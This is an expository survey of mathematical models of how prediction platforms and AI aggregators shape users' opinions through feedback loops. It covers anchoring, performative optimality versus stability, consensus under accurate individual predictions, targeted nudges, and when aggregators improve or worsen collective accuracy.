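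Early ratings lose their influence even more slowly on a site that averages all past ratings. Suppose a restaurant's first customer gives it a 5 and each later customer would independently give it a 3. After 100 ratings, the displayed average would be 3.02 if later customers ignored it, about 3.23 if each had a reliance of 0.5, and about 4.3 if each had a reliance of 0.9. The gap between this average and 3 shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1 − β), where n is the number of ratings and β is the reliance. Halving the gap takes four times as many ratings at β = 0.5 and about a thousand times as many at β = 0.9.

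Hardt proves a similar law for language models that train on a growing pool of human text and text from earlier models. If a tenth of each round's additions is fresh human text, the first model's influence fades like t^−0.1 after t rounds. It fades much faster if each round's model trains only on fresh text and the latest model's output, with the fresh share held constant. That share can also shrink over time, but if it shrinks so fast that the shares add up to a finite number, part of the first model's influence is permanent. With no fresh text, the model stays where it began.

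| Platform's choice | Anchored users | Unanchored users |
|---|---|---|
| Training weights q_i | Display weights each user by q_i(1 − β_i) | Consensus weights each user by q_i/β_i |
| Constant offset b | Average shifts by βb/(1 − β), unless the scale ends first | Average drifts to the end of the scale |
| Share ω pulled toward s | Target gets weight βω/(1 − β + βω) | Target gets all the weight |
| First output | No lasting effect | Keeps weight β/(β + 1 − ρ) |
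| Speed of updating | Changes only how long convergence takes | Changes the weight of the first output |

All rows except the first assume that every user has the same reliance, which is below 1 when users are anchored. The first row also assumes that the platform always shows the current weighted average.

The platform does not affect the long-run average opinion if it shows an unweighted, undistorted mean, it has no starting value of its own, and everyone relies on it equally. The starting value makes no difference if users are anchored. Under other conditions, the average stays the same only if two effects happen to cancel, as when the opponents' extra posts made up for their greater reliance on the platform. The platform controls only some of these conditions, since users decide how much to rely on it.

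### Does a platform need to intend any of this?

Several of these distortions can arise by accident, because some people post more than others or because an engineer added a penalty for other reasons. A platform that aims only for accuracy is a harder case.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the problem by splitting a platform's error into two parts. Suppose the platform currently shows f and considers showing g instead. Let D(f) and D(g) be the distributions of opinions that each display produces, and let R(g, D) be the average error of g when opinions have distribution D. Then

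R(g, D(g)) = R(g, D(f)) + [R(g, D(g)) − R(g, D(f))].

The first term on the right is the error that g would have if nobody changed their opinion. Reducing it is *learning*, which is all that ordinary machine learning tries to do. The bracket is the change in error caused by people's reaction to the new display. Reducing error through that term is *steering*. A display is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes the whole left-hand side. A performatively stable display only has to be the best fit for the opinions it has already produced.

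For the two anchored groups with equal training weights, raising the display from the stable 0.60 to the optimum of about 0.71 lowers the average squared error in predicting individual opinions from 0.0096 to 0.0074, even though the display ends up 0.04 above the actual average. Measured against current opinions, the change would raise the error to 0.0227, but people then move closer to the new number, which reduces the error by 0.0153.

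This incentive depends on unequal reliance. An anchored user's distance from the display is always (1 − β_i)(x_i* − f), so the average squared error is smallest when

f = Σ(1 − β_i)² x_i* / Σ(1 − β_i)².

The stable display uses the weights 1 − β_i without the square. Squaring the weights gives the least reliant users even more influence, because the platform is least able to move their opinions toward the display. If everyone is equally reliant, both formulas give the average innate opinion, and a platform that minimizes squared error has no reason to steer.

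That reassuring result does not hold when opinions are yes or no. A population is then most predictable when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so a forecaster gains by pushing people toward the answer already ahead. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) examines an expert whose forecast of an event's probability pulls that probability toward the forecast, by the same formula that anchored users follow. The expert is paid by a proper scoring rule, which makes honest forecasts optimal when forecasts have no influence. Chan proves that when forecasts do have influence, no such rule makes the honest forecast optimal unless the probability is exactly 50 percent or the outcome is certain. Under the squared-error rule, the expert forecasts too high when the probability is above 50 percent and too low when it is below.

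Suppose 60 percent of people would say yes if they saw no forecast, and everyone has a reliance of 0.4. Under Chan's formula, with no penalty for dishonesty, the pollster does best to publish 80 percent, which raises actual support to 68 percent. At a reliance of 0.5 or more, the pollster does best to announce that everybody will say yes. The incentive favors neither answer, since the same pollster would publish 20 percent if support started at 40. The biased coin of Perdomo and colleagues leads to the same arithmetic. The direction of the distortion also depends on how people respond. In a second version of Chan's model, extreme forecasts make the result closer, as when a candidate's voters stay home because victory looks certain, so the pollster does better to understate the lead.

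However, a platform that aims for accuracy won't necessarily find the optimum. If it displayed 0.71 and simply retrained on the latest opinions, it would observe an average of 0.67, immediately lower its display, and eventually return to 0.60. Perdomo argues that more sophisticated algorithms that keep their forecasts calibrated also naturally end up at stable points rather than optimal ones. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable measures of error, every stable point lies near every optimum if people react only weakly to the forecasts.

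To find the optimum, a platform has to try different displays and see how people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data collected under one display generally don't reveal how well another would perform. This makes optimality much harder to check than stability. But large platforms routinely run experiments. If a platform showed slightly different numbers to random groups of anchored users, and kept the number that best predicted the later opinions of the group that saw it, the number it displayed would move from 0.60 toward 0.71 without anyone there intending to steer opinion. The platform's possible gain is limited by how far it can move people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call its performative power.

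The intention that matters may therefore be only a choice of what to measure. Chan proposes changing that choice by paying the expert a fixed amount whatever happens and penalizing the expert if an audit finds that the forecast differed from the probability the event would have had without the forecast. Keeping the scoring rule and adding audits helps only partly. If the expected penalty equals the squared distance from the honest forecast, the pollster publishes about 63 percent instead of 80. Chan admits that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm in this way. The auditor would also have to know what people would have thought without the forecast, which nobody observes directly.

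## What changes when users also influence one another?

The platforms considered so far mostly showed everyone the same number, and their users never talked to each other. Wu and colleagues study a platform that predicts each user's opinion separately, and whose users talk to their friends between predictions. Their main result is that a platform that predicts everyone's opinion accurately can bring a network close to agreement, even if its members are stubborn and would keep disagreeing without the platform.

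### The three steps of a round

The model starts from everyone's innate opinion x* and a network of mutual friendships. Each round has three steps.

1. The platform shows user i a prediction f_i, and the user moves toward it, to z_i = (1 − β_i)x_i* + β_i f_i.
2. Friends talk for K turns. In each turn, user i's opinion becomes (1 − α_i)z_i + α_i × (the average of their friends' current opinions).
3. The platform observes the opinions people now express, and retrains on them to produce the next predictions.

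The second step follows the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, except that during a conversation people are stubborn about z_i, the opinion they held after seeing the prediction, rather than about their innate opinion. Most of the results depend on this difference.

In the baseline case, which Wu and colleagues call perfect prediction, the platform predicts that each user will repeat the opinion they expressed at the end of the last round. In the first round, it predicts each user's innate opinion.

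Suppose two friends know only each other, have innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, and have a peer susceptibility of 1/3. Their opinions are 0.4 and 0.6 after one turn of conversation, and about 0.33 and 0.67 after two. If they keep talking without a platform, their opinions settle at 0.35 and 0.65, so the gap between them is 0.3, half the original 0.6.

Both friends now have a platform reliance of 0.9. The platform has observed 0.35 and 0.65, so it predicts those values. In the second round the friends start their conversation from 0.335 and 0.665 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, and end it at about 0.42 and 0.58. After the third round they are at about 0.45 and 0.55, and in the long run they settle at 0.473 and 0.527, which shrinks the gap between them to 0.055.

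The platform shows each friend only the opinion that friend gave after their last conversation. Because the friends rely on it, they begin the next conversation from a compromise they have already made, and then they compromise again. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, a summary of the same work, that disagreement falls with each retraining because the predictions follow people's opinions as those opinions change.

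### How much disagreement survives

The calculation for two friends extends to any network in which everyone has the same number of friends, the same α and the same β. In such a network, disagreement can be split into separate patterns, and conversation shrinks each pattern by its own factor, λ. Suppose a pattern starts at size d and has a long-run size of g. Before each conversation its size is (1 − β)d + βg, and conversation multiplies this by λ, so

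g = λ[(1 − β)d + βg], which gives g/d = λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ).

If the platform instead shows everyone the mean, the display contains no disagreement. The disagreement before each conversation is then only (1 − β)d, and the surviving share is λ(1 − β).

The value of λ depends on who is friends with whom. In each pattern, the average deviation of a person's friends from the overall mean is μ times the person's own deviation. If conversation continues until it settles, each deviation satisfies x = (1 − α)z + αμx, so λ = (1 − α)/(1 − αμ). For the two friends, whose opinions are on opposite sides of the mean, μ is −1 and λ is 0.5.

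In this example, a population is split into two large political camps of equal size. Everyone has 95 percent of their friends in their own camp, friendships within each camp are spread evenly, and α is 0.5. For the disagreement between the camps, μ = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and λ is about 0.91. For disagreements inside a camp, μ is about 0 because a person's friends include people on both sides of the camp's average, and λ is 0.5. The table gives the share of each disagreement that remains when β = 0.9.

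| Disagreement | Conversation only (λ) | Accurate individual predictions | Everyone sees the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a camp | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.05 |
| Between the camps | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| Among people with no friends | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The last row follows from the formula with λ = 1. Individual predictions don't homogenize opinions when people don't talk, because each user sees only their own opinion and has no reason to change it. Hardt's analysis of retraining, which leaves out peers, is consistent with this, since each prediction evolves independently. ELLIS Institute Tübingen describes a powerful homogenizing effect even from perfectly accurate predictions, but in this model the predictions only amplify homogenization that conversation has begun. Showing everyone the mean homogenizes opinions even without conversation.

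The camps also show that this amplification is uneven. If the camps' innate averages are 0.2 and 0.8, individual predictions halve the gap between them to 0.3, but shrink a gap of 0.3 between two people in the same camp to only 0.027. Overall disagreement falls, as the theorems imply, but each camp becomes nearly uniform while the two remain well apart, which an observer might well call polarization. Showing everyone the mean would leave the camps only about 0.055 apart.

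### Stable points and consensus

Wu and colleagues prove that accurate individual predictions lead to a unique stable point under weak conditions. A chain of friendships must link any two people, and at least one person must have a peer susceptibility below 1. It does not matter how much anyone relies on the platform. (If everyone's reliance is exactly 1, "unique" refers to the opinions people reach when the first predictions equal their innate views.)

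If everyone's β is below 1, the bound on the remaining distance is multiplied each round by the highest β in the network, so higher reliance slows convergence. Convergence can be much faster than this bound guarantees. For the two friends, the distance is multiplied by βλ = 0.45 each round, because their average opinion starts at its final value and only their disagreement has to change.

If conditions are equal, as in the table, and α and β are strictly between 0 and 1, the average opinion stays at the innate average and the variance falls as β rises. The variance is multiplied by the square of the factor in the table, so a surviving share of 0.5 between the camps leaves a quarter of the original variance.

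The consensus theorem drops the requirement that everyone have the same number of friends and the same α. As everyone's reliance rises toward 1, all opinions approach one common value, provided everyone's peer susceptibility is strictly between 0 and 1. In DeGroot's model, people must be fully open to reach consensus, and even then they may swap views forever. Here, partial stubbornness stops the swapping, while the platform keeps that stubbornness from preserving disagreement.

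At β = 1, people start each round from the opinion they expressed at the end of the last one and stubbornly defend that opinion. They still give up some ground during the conversation, and in the next round they defend their new position. Their innate opinions affect only the first round.

This limiting process does not require a platform. Control theorists study the same chain of conversations as a model of long negotiations, including the UN climate talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. Tian and Wang (2016), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, had already worked out when stubborn people reach consensus over a sequence of issues. Wu and colleagues add a reason why people might begin each conversation where the last one ended, and describe what happens when they do so only partly.

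People may compromise in one round and refuse to in another. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models a group that votes after each discussion. Anyone whose opinion is too far from the median refuses to move in the next discussion, and everyone else compromises. In the paper's example, one person starts at 1 and four start at 0. When people compromise, they give a weight of a tenth to the opinion they brought into the discussion and the rest to the group's average. Without the votes, they all end up at 0.2, the average of their starting opinions. With the votes, the outlier refuses to move in the first discussion, and the other four rise to about 0.64. The outlier is then close enough to the median to compromise too, and the group settles at 5/7, or about 0.71.

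Wang and colleagues prove that opinions always converge in their model, as long as influence can travel between any two people. They guarantee consensus only if people will tolerate differences of at least half the initial range of opinion. A platform whose users become more stubborn when they feel outnumbered might therefore not produce the consensus that Wu and colleagues predict, or might produce one at a very different value.

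As for the value itself, Wu and colleagues show that it is a weighted average of innate opinions. If all reliances rise to 1 together and friends talk until their opinions settle, the model can be solved for the weights. Person i's weight is proportional to

d_i(1 − α_i)/α_i,

where d_i is their number of friends. Popular people and stubborn people count most. Between two friends with peer susceptibilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the more stubborn one has four times as much influence on the outcome. Platform reliance is not in the formula, although without it the two would not have reached a consensus.

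### When the average moves

The average is only guaranteed to stay the same if everyone has the same number of friends, which is true of few networks. Suppose Ada again starts at 1, Ben and Cleo start at 0, and α is 1/2, but people now average only their friends' opinions, not their own. Conversation alone takes them to about 0.58, 0.17 and 0.08, which lowers their average from 0.333 to 0.278. Adding a platform that predicts each of them accurately, with β = 0.9, takes them to about 0.31, 0.24 and 0.22, with an average of 0.254. As β approaches 1, all three approach 0.25, because Ben has twice as many friends as either of the others. If Ben had started at 1 instead of Ada, they would approach 0.5.

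Conversation had already moved the average in Ben's direction, and the platform moved it further.

Unequal reliance moves the average too, for a different reason. Return to the opponents and supporters of a policy, whose average rose from 0.44 to 0.60 when the platform showed everyone the mean, because the opponents relied on it more (0.8 against 0.4). With accurate individual predictions and no conversation, it would stay at 0.44, since nobody would learn what anyone else thought. Now suppose that everyone knows everyone, that α is 1/2 and that conversations run until they settle. In a large population, the average then gives each person a weight proportional to

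(1 − β_i)/(1 − (1 − α)β_i).

The opponents settle at 0.50 and the supporters at 0.65, so the average is 0.56. Neither conversation alone nor accurate individual predictions alone would have moved the average. In conversation both groups compromise, and the platform then shows each person their own compromise. The opponents mostly accept it as their starting point for the next round, while the supporters return most of the way to their original view.

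If α is close to 0, everyone's weight is nearly the same. As α approaches 1, the weights approach 1 − β_i, the weights for a platform that displays the mean. Wu and colleagues prove the same formula for fully open users in any network where opinions can settle and nobody has extra influence over the others. If friends always talk until they agree, a platform that predicts each of them accurately is in effect showing them all the mean.

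### Users the platform has not observed

Accurate individual predictions don't change the opinion of someone with a peer susceptibility of 0, because friends don't affect this person and the platform only shows them their own opinion. This is why the consensus theorem requires everyone to be at least slightly open to their friends.

The immunity disappears when the platform has to guess some users' opinions. Wu and colleagues consider a platform that observes only some users, in a connected part of the network. It predicts those users' opinions accurately and shows everyone else the average of the opinions it has observed. They prove that changing one observed user's innate opinion would change the opinion an unobserved user ends up with, even if the unobserved user ignores friends completely. This requires the unobserved user to rely on the platform at least a little and the observed users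 to be partly open to their friends. The observed user whose innate opinion changes must also keep some of that opinion after seeing a prediction, which a reliance below 1 ensures.

Suppose someone ignores their friends, has an innate opinion of 0.2, and has a reliance of 0.9. If the platform observes this person, it predicts 0.2 and they keep saying 0.2. If it doesn't, it predicts the average opinion of the people it does observe. When that average settles at 0.6, the person says 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, and each further 0.1 rise in the average raises their stated opinion by 0.09. So in this model, a stubborn person who keeps their data from the platform becomes easier to influence, because the platform replaces the missing data with other people's opinions. Real recommenders can often do better than a plain average, but they still have to base their guesses about a new user on other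 people's data.

An unobserved person can also influence the platform's average through their friends. Even if that person ignores their friends, the friends hear an opinion of 0.56 instead of 0.2. If the platform observes the friends, its next average includes their reaction. Wu and colleagues show that when everyone's reliance is 1, the whole population reaches consensus even if some or all of the unobserved users ignore their friends.

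### Nudging one person

A false prediction shown to one person can affect even someone who ignores the platform, because friends still influence that person's opinion. Wu and colleagues prove that this indirect effect grows as other users rely more on the platform.

The proof assumes n people who are all friends with each other, each with an innate opinion of 0 and the same peer susceptibility α, strictly between 0 and 1. Conversations run until they settle. The platform always shows one person, Jo, a prediction of s > 0. Another person, Lee, ignores the platform. The other n − 2 people have a reliance of γ and see accurate predictions.

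The result can be derived in a few lines. Let z_i be the opinion person i brings into a conversation, and let Z be the sum of these opinions. When everyone knows everyone, conversation redistributes opinion without changing the total, and person i ends up at

x_i = ψ₁z_i + ψ₂Z, where ψ₁ = (1 − α)(n − 1)/(n − 1 + α) and ψ₂ = α/(n − 1 + α).

Here ψ₁ + nψ₂ = 1. Jo enters each conversation with a = β_Jo × s, and Lee enters with 0. Each of the others enters with γx, where x is the opinion they expressed in the last round. At the stable point x = ψ₁γx + ψ₂Z, so x = ψ₂Z/(1 − γψ₁). The sum of the opinions entering the conversation is then

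Z = a + (n − 2)γψ₂Z/(1 − γψ₁).

Solving for Z, and using (n − 2)ψ₂ = 1 − ψ₁ − 2ψ₂, gives

Z = a(1 − γψ₁)/(1 − γ + 2γψ₂).

Lee's opinion is ψ₂Z and the average is Z/n. The derivative of Z with respect to γ has the same sign as (n − 2)ψ₂, so Lee's opinion and the average both rise with γ if there is anyone besides Jo and Lee.

(The appendix to the paper gives a formula with an extra term, −γ²ψ₁ψ₂, in the denominator. That can't be right, because with only Jo and Lee in the network the answer would depend on the reliance of people who don't exist. The theorem itself is correct.)

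The following table uses ten people, α = 0.5, a reliance of 0.9 for Jo, and a false prediction of 1.

| Reliance of the other eight (γ) | Jo | Lee | Each of the other eight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first row gives the effect one would expect if the false prediction were a single shock that traveled through friendships once. With γ = 0.9, the effect on Lee is about three times as large. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary models of social influence give only a lower bound on what a platform can do by targeting individuals.

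When the other eight rely on the platform completely, the effect on Lee is n/2 times as large as in the first row, which is five times here. The eight no longer have any lasting view of their own, so they settle halfway between the two people who enter every conversation with a fixed opinion, Jo at 0.9 and Lee at 0.

The halfway point is the same however many people there are. In a network of 1,000, with γ = 1, one false prediction would still move Lee to about 0.23, but each round would close only about a thousandth of the remaining gap, so closing half the gap would take roughly 700 rounds. With γ = 0.9, Lee would move by about 0.0025. The theorem holds in every case, but if a platform has many users who are somewhat attached to their own views, it would need to target far more than one of them.

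### Simulations on a real network

Wu and colleagues tested whether their results hold outside these tidy networks by simulating the loop on a connected sample of 2,163 people from Pokec, a Slovak social network. They converted the smoking information in each person's profile into a sentiment score, which they treated as the person's innate opinion. They used a language model to turn other profile information into features from which a platform could predict that opinion.

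Wu and colleagues compared four predictors. One used every user's last opinion, as in the theorems. The other three were trained on 80 percent of the users: an average, a linear regression, and a small neural network. The platform retrained 30 times, and friends talked for 100 turns between retrainings. With all four predictors, disagreement fell below both its innate level and the level that conversation alone would produce. They report that the variance was close to zero by the end.

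The simulation uses real friendships and real answers about smoking, but nobody measured how far these people move toward a prediction or toward their friends. The researchers drew each person's reliance on the prediction at random around an average of about 0.9, so a typical user gives the prediction nine times as much weight as their own view. They set peer susceptibility at about 0.1 on average. The simulation can show that the theorems do not depend on perfect predictors or regular networks, but it cannot show that predictions make people's attitudes to smoking more alike.

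"Close to zero" also needs careful interpretation for the predictor that knows everyone's last opinion. With α = 0.1, users influence one another only weakly, and λ is at least 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. On a regular network with β = 0.9, at least 31 percent of every disagreement would survive, which is about 10 percent of its variance. The Pokec network is not regular and its users differ in reliance, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a good deal of disagreement could remain even when the variance is very small.

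Wu and colleagues also simulated both kinds of spillover. For the first, they picked an unobserved user who ignored friends and had an innate opinion of 0, then changed the innate opinions of a tenth of the observed users to 1. With the linear regression, this changed the opinion the user settled on. With the neural network, opinions sometimes diverged and showed no clear trend, which the researchers leave for future work. The theorem covers only a platform that fills in the average, and a more flexible predictor can evidently react to new data in less orderly ways.

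For the second kind, they steered a random tenth of all users toward 1 and tracked the opinion of one user who ignored the platform. That opinion moved further from its starting point as the retraining continued, and further than it would have if only the steered users had relied on the platform. This happened with all four predictors.

In the revised version of May 2026, Wu and colleagues added a network of 1,789 people from the review site Yelp and replaced the neural network with LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees. They also raised the assumed average peer susceptibility, α, to about 0.9. At α = 0.9, conversation alone would remove 90 percent of a disagreement for which μ is 0, compared with 10 percent at α = 0.1, leaving much less for the platform to do. The direction of the results stays the same, but their size depends on numbers that nobody has estimated for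 these users.

### When people reject distant predictions

In all of these results, a user moves the same fraction of the way toward a prediction no matter how far it is from their opinion. Psychologists have long found that people favor claims near what they already believe, a tendency called confirmation bias.

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, build this tendency into a model with friends. Opinions run from −1 to 1. A person's next opinion is a weighted average of their friends' opinions and a response to the recommendation u, which equals

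u × exp(−κ(u − x)²),

where x is the person's current opinion and κ is how sensitive they are to the distance. A recommendation equal to x has its full effect, and one far from x has almost none.

In the first case, the platform shows everyone the same recommendation in every round. A moderate recommendation can bring the whole group to the recommended opinion. If κ is 4 and a group that agrees on 0 repeatedly sees 0.7, it ends up at 0.7. But when the recommendation is above about 0.78, a second stable outcome appears far below it. If the same group repeatedly sees 0.9, it stays at about 0.05, whereas a group that already agreed on an opinion above about 0.55 would reach 0.9. A more extreme recommendation can therefore move opinion less than a moderate one.

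This comes partly from the choice of formula. When people reject a recommendation, their response falls to 0, the middle of the scale, rather than to their own opinion. A group that agrees on 0.4 and sees 0.9 therefore drifts down to 0.05. If rejection left people's opinions unchanged, a distant recommendation would have no effect instead of moving them further from it.

Personal recommendations avoid the problem. Grünter and colleagues prove that a platform which chooses the most effective recommendation for each person in each round will bring everyone to its target in the shortest possible time, wherever they start. For someone whose opinion is at 0, with κ = 4, the most effective recommendation is about 0.35. As their opinion moves, the platform can show them something further along. Even when people's sensitivity is uncertain, the platform can still reach the target by planning for the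 worst case.

Confirmation bias could weaken the effect of showing users a shared mean. Users have little reason to reject an accurate individual prediction, since it is never far from what they last said. But the mean may be very far from the opinion of someone in a small camp. If such people discount the mean, showing it could homogenize a divided population less than the table above suggests, and perhaps less than individual predictions would. Wu and colleagues do not model this, and Grünter and colleagues study a platform with a fixed target rather than one that learns from its users.

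A stronger platform can make consensus more or less likely, depending on a model's assumptions. In *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022), people again learn both from their neighbors and from what a platform shows them, and in the long run they either reach consensus or keep disagreeing. Consensus is likely when the platform is weak and people with different initial opinions have many connections to each other. In Wu and colleagues' model, by contrast, strong reliance on the platform removes disagreement, because the platform passes on whatever compromise people have already reached.

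## Does the feedback bring the shared opinion closer to the truth?

When a question has a right answer, feedback from a platform can leave people better or worse informed. Acemoglu and colleagues study this for unanchored users who also talk to each other. In their model, whether the aggregator helps or harms accuracy depends on whose beliefs it trains on, how quickly it updates and how segregated the population is.

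### The model

Everyone starts from their own noisy reading of some fact. In the first round, people talk to the people they know, while the aggregator computes its first output from everyone's starting beliefs. After that, beliefs and output change together:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) × (the weighted average of beliefs in person i's network) + β_i f(t)

f(t+1) = ρ f(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ q_i x_i(t).

The *efficient benchmark* is the plain average of all the readings. The *learning gap* is the distance between this benchmark and the consensus people eventually reach. An aggregator improves learning if it makes the gap smaller.

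Given a network in which conversation alone would lead to consensus, people also reach one with the aggregator, as long as everyone's reliance and the persistence lie strictly between 0 and 1. Its value is

c = (q + zT) x(0) / (1 + z_1 + … + z_n), where z = (1 − ρ) q [I − (I − B)T]⁻¹.

Here q is the row of training weights, T is the matrix of weights people give each other, B has the reliances on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. The formula comes from tracing a belief back to its sources. The aggregator takes its new information from person i with weight q_i. Person i got their belief partly from the aggregator, with weight β_i, and partly from the people they know. The inverse matrix adds up the chains of conversation of every length that come before the trace returns to the aggregator. Before the division, the aggregator's first output has weight 1 and person i's belief after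 the first conversation has weight z_i. The division makes the weights in the consensus add up to 1.

### One majority and one minority

Most of the paper's results concern a population with two groups. Suppose the majority is four times as large as the minority, and two people from the same group are four times as likely to know each other as two people from different groups. The second ratio is called the *homophily*, h. A member of the majority then gives 16/17 of their attention to their own group, and a member of the minority gives half.

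The majority starts with a belief of 1 and the minority with 0, so the consensus equals the majority's share of the influence. The benchmark is 0.8, because the majority has 80 percent of the readings. Conversation alone leads to a consensus of 68/76, or about 0.895, so the learning gap is 0.095. The majority has too much influence because each of its members knows about 17 people for every 8 that a member of the minority knows.

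With an aggregator, and with β = 0.5 for everyone and ρ = 0.5, the effect on the learning gap depends on the majority's training weight. If that weight is 0.8, the majority's share of the population, the aggregator's first output is 0.8. By then, conversation has moved the majority to 0.941 and the minority to 0.5. In the next round they move to 0.858 and 0.760, and eventually everyone agrees on about 0.834, so the aggregator removes nearly two thirds of the learning gap. If the majority's training weight is 0.95, the consensus is about 0.930, and the gap is larger than it was without the aggregator. The weight would be 0.95 if each member of the majority posted 4.75 times as much as each member of the minority and the platform trained on every post.

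When both groups have the same reliance, the closed form simplifies to

c = (1 − W)s + Wq,

where s is the consensus that conversation alone would produce and q is now the majority's total training weight. With m for the ratio of the groups' sizes, the aggregator's weight W is

W = β(1 + k) / [β(1 + k) + 1 − ρ], where k = (1 + β − ρ) m(h² − 1) / [(m² + 1)h + 2m].

In the example, W is about 0.64, so the consensus lies somewhat closer to q than to 0.895. Any q between about 0.60 and 0.895 brings the consensus closer to the truth than conversation alone does. The best choice is 0.747, a little below the majority's share of the population, because the aggregator has to offset the extra influence that conversation gives the majority.

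### Favoring the majority or the minority

The same formula explains why training heavily on the majority does harm. As homophily rises from 1, where people mix freely, the conversation-only consensus rises from 0.8 toward m²/(m² + 1), which is 16/17 or about 0.941 here. If q is above that limit, it exceeds the conversation-only consensus at every level of segregation, so mixing it in moves the consensus further from the benchmark. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the gap also keeps growing as the groups become more segregated. A training weight slightly below the limit can help or do harm, depending on the level of segregation. A q of 0.92 does harm when h = 4 but helps slightly when h = 20, because at h = 20 conversation alone would give the majority even more influence.

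Giving the minority extra weight in training helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, and only if people don't rely on the aggregator too much. The table shows the results when the minority, a fifth of the population, gets 60 percent of the training weight (q = 0.4), with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. The benchmark is 0.8 throughout.

| Homophily h | Conversation only | With the aggregator | Effect |
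|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.733 | Harms |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.770 | Helps |
| 4 | 0.895 | 0.782 | Helps |
| 20 | 0.931 | 0.703 | Helps |
| 100 | 0.939 | 0.534 | Harms |

When people mix freely, there is no distortion to correct, so any tilt is an error. With some segregation, the majority has too much influence, and the tilt offsets the excess. But segregation also increases W. Once the groups hardly talk to each other, the aggregator is the main channel between them, and the consensus moves toward its training weight of 0.4. In this example, the aggregator helps when h is between about 1.6 and 29. If reliance were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same training weight would do harm at every level of segregation.

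### How fast should the aggregator update?

A company that knew h and everyone's reliance could calculate a good training weight. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company doesn't know them, and look for *robust improvement*, which means that a single training weight beats having no aggregator at every level of homophily within some range, and for every pair of reliances between 0 and 1. They prove that there is a threshold for the persistence ρ above which some range of weights is robust. Below it, the set of robust weights has measure zero, so no range of weights works, however narrow.

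An example shows how fast updating causes trouble. Suppose h = 80 and q = 0.75. Conversation alone would lead to 0.939.

| Reliance | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority 0.9, minority 0.1 | 0.484 | 0.671 |
| Majority 0.1, minority 0.9 | 0.933 | 0.841 |

With fast updating, the result depends mostly on which group relies on the aggregator. In the first row, the majority follows it closely while the minority barely moves, so the aggregator keeps passing the minority's belief on to the majority. The consensus overshoots the benchmark so far that people would have been better off without the aggregator. With slow updating, the aggregator mostly repeats its first output, computed before any conversation had distorted people's beliefs. Both outcomes are then closer to 0.75 and improve on 0.939.

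The threshold can be very high. The paper proves that it is at least one half, but the formulas in the proof give a more exact value for particular cases. If the majority is four times the minority and h may be anywhere from 10 to 100, the threshold is about 0.986. An aggregator that slow would need about 50 rounds to replace half of its old output, which is probably too slow for a chatbot that people expect to know about last month's events.

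However, robust improvement is a severe test because it must hold even when the majority relies on the aggregator almost completely and the minority ignores it. The theorem also assumes strong segregation. For a majority of this size, it is sufficient but not necessary that h is above 8 throughout the range and that the range extends beyond 80. In the original example with h = 4, a training weight of 0.71 improves learning for every combination of reliances and at every speed. The proof that fast updating fails needs only one very segregated network, so the difficulty comes more from extreme segregation combined with unknown reliance than from uncertainty about segregation.

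Slow updating also does not fix bad training weights. With h = 4, a reliance of 0.5 in both groups and q = 0.95, the consensus is about 0.924 when ρ is near 0 and 0.943 when ρ = 0.9. Slow updating makes people's final belief depend more on the training weights, so it helps only if the weights are good. When everyone has this reliance, a faster aggregator has less influence and its mistakes matter less, so the range of helpful weights is wider under fast updating, from about 0.53 to 0.895, compared with 0.68 to 0.895 for ρ = 0.9.

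### One global aggregator or several local ones

The last part of the paper adds a second topic. One topic might be a regional industry and the other a local hospital. The majority has readings only on the first topic and the minority only on the second. People without a reading on a topic start at 0, and the efficient answer on each topic is now 1, the average reading among people who have one.

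A *local aggregator* covers one topic and trains only on the group that knows about it. Both groups see its output, but the informed group relies on it more. A *global aggregator* covers both topics with the same training weights and the same pattern of reliance. In the following table, h = 4 and ρ = 0.5. The informed group's reliance on its local aggregator is 0.5, and the other group's is 0.3. For the global aggregator, q is 0.8 and everyone's reliance is 0.5.

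| | First topic | Second topic | Sum of learning gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.895 | 0.105 | 1 |
| Global aggregator | 0.834 | 0.166 | 1 |
| Local aggregators | 0.961 | 0.625 | 0.414 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators always improve learning on both topics compared with conversation alone, and that replacing them with a global aggregator always worsens learning on at least one topic. The second result follows from the first. With a global aggregator, the consensus on the first topic equals the majority's share of the influence, and the consensus on the second equals the minority's. These shares add up to 1, so the two learning gaps do too, whatever the training weights. The gaps also add up to 1 with conversation alone. Local aggregators make both gaps smaller than conversation does, so their sum is below 1, and at least one gap must be larger with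 a global aggregator.

The theorem depends heavily on its definitions. It assumes that a local aggregator trains on the people who know the answer. If the one for the first topic trained on the minority instead, with the same reliances, the consensus would fall to 0.384, far below the 0.895 that people would reach by talking. The paper's definition would also let one large company's system count as a collection of local aggregators if it gave more weight to doctors on medical questions and to farmers on crops. The theorem is therefore more an argument against using the same weights for every subject than against large systems as such. It also assumes that people who know nothing about a topic keep contributing their 0 to the conversation as if it were evidence, which is part of the reason conversation does so badly on the second topic.

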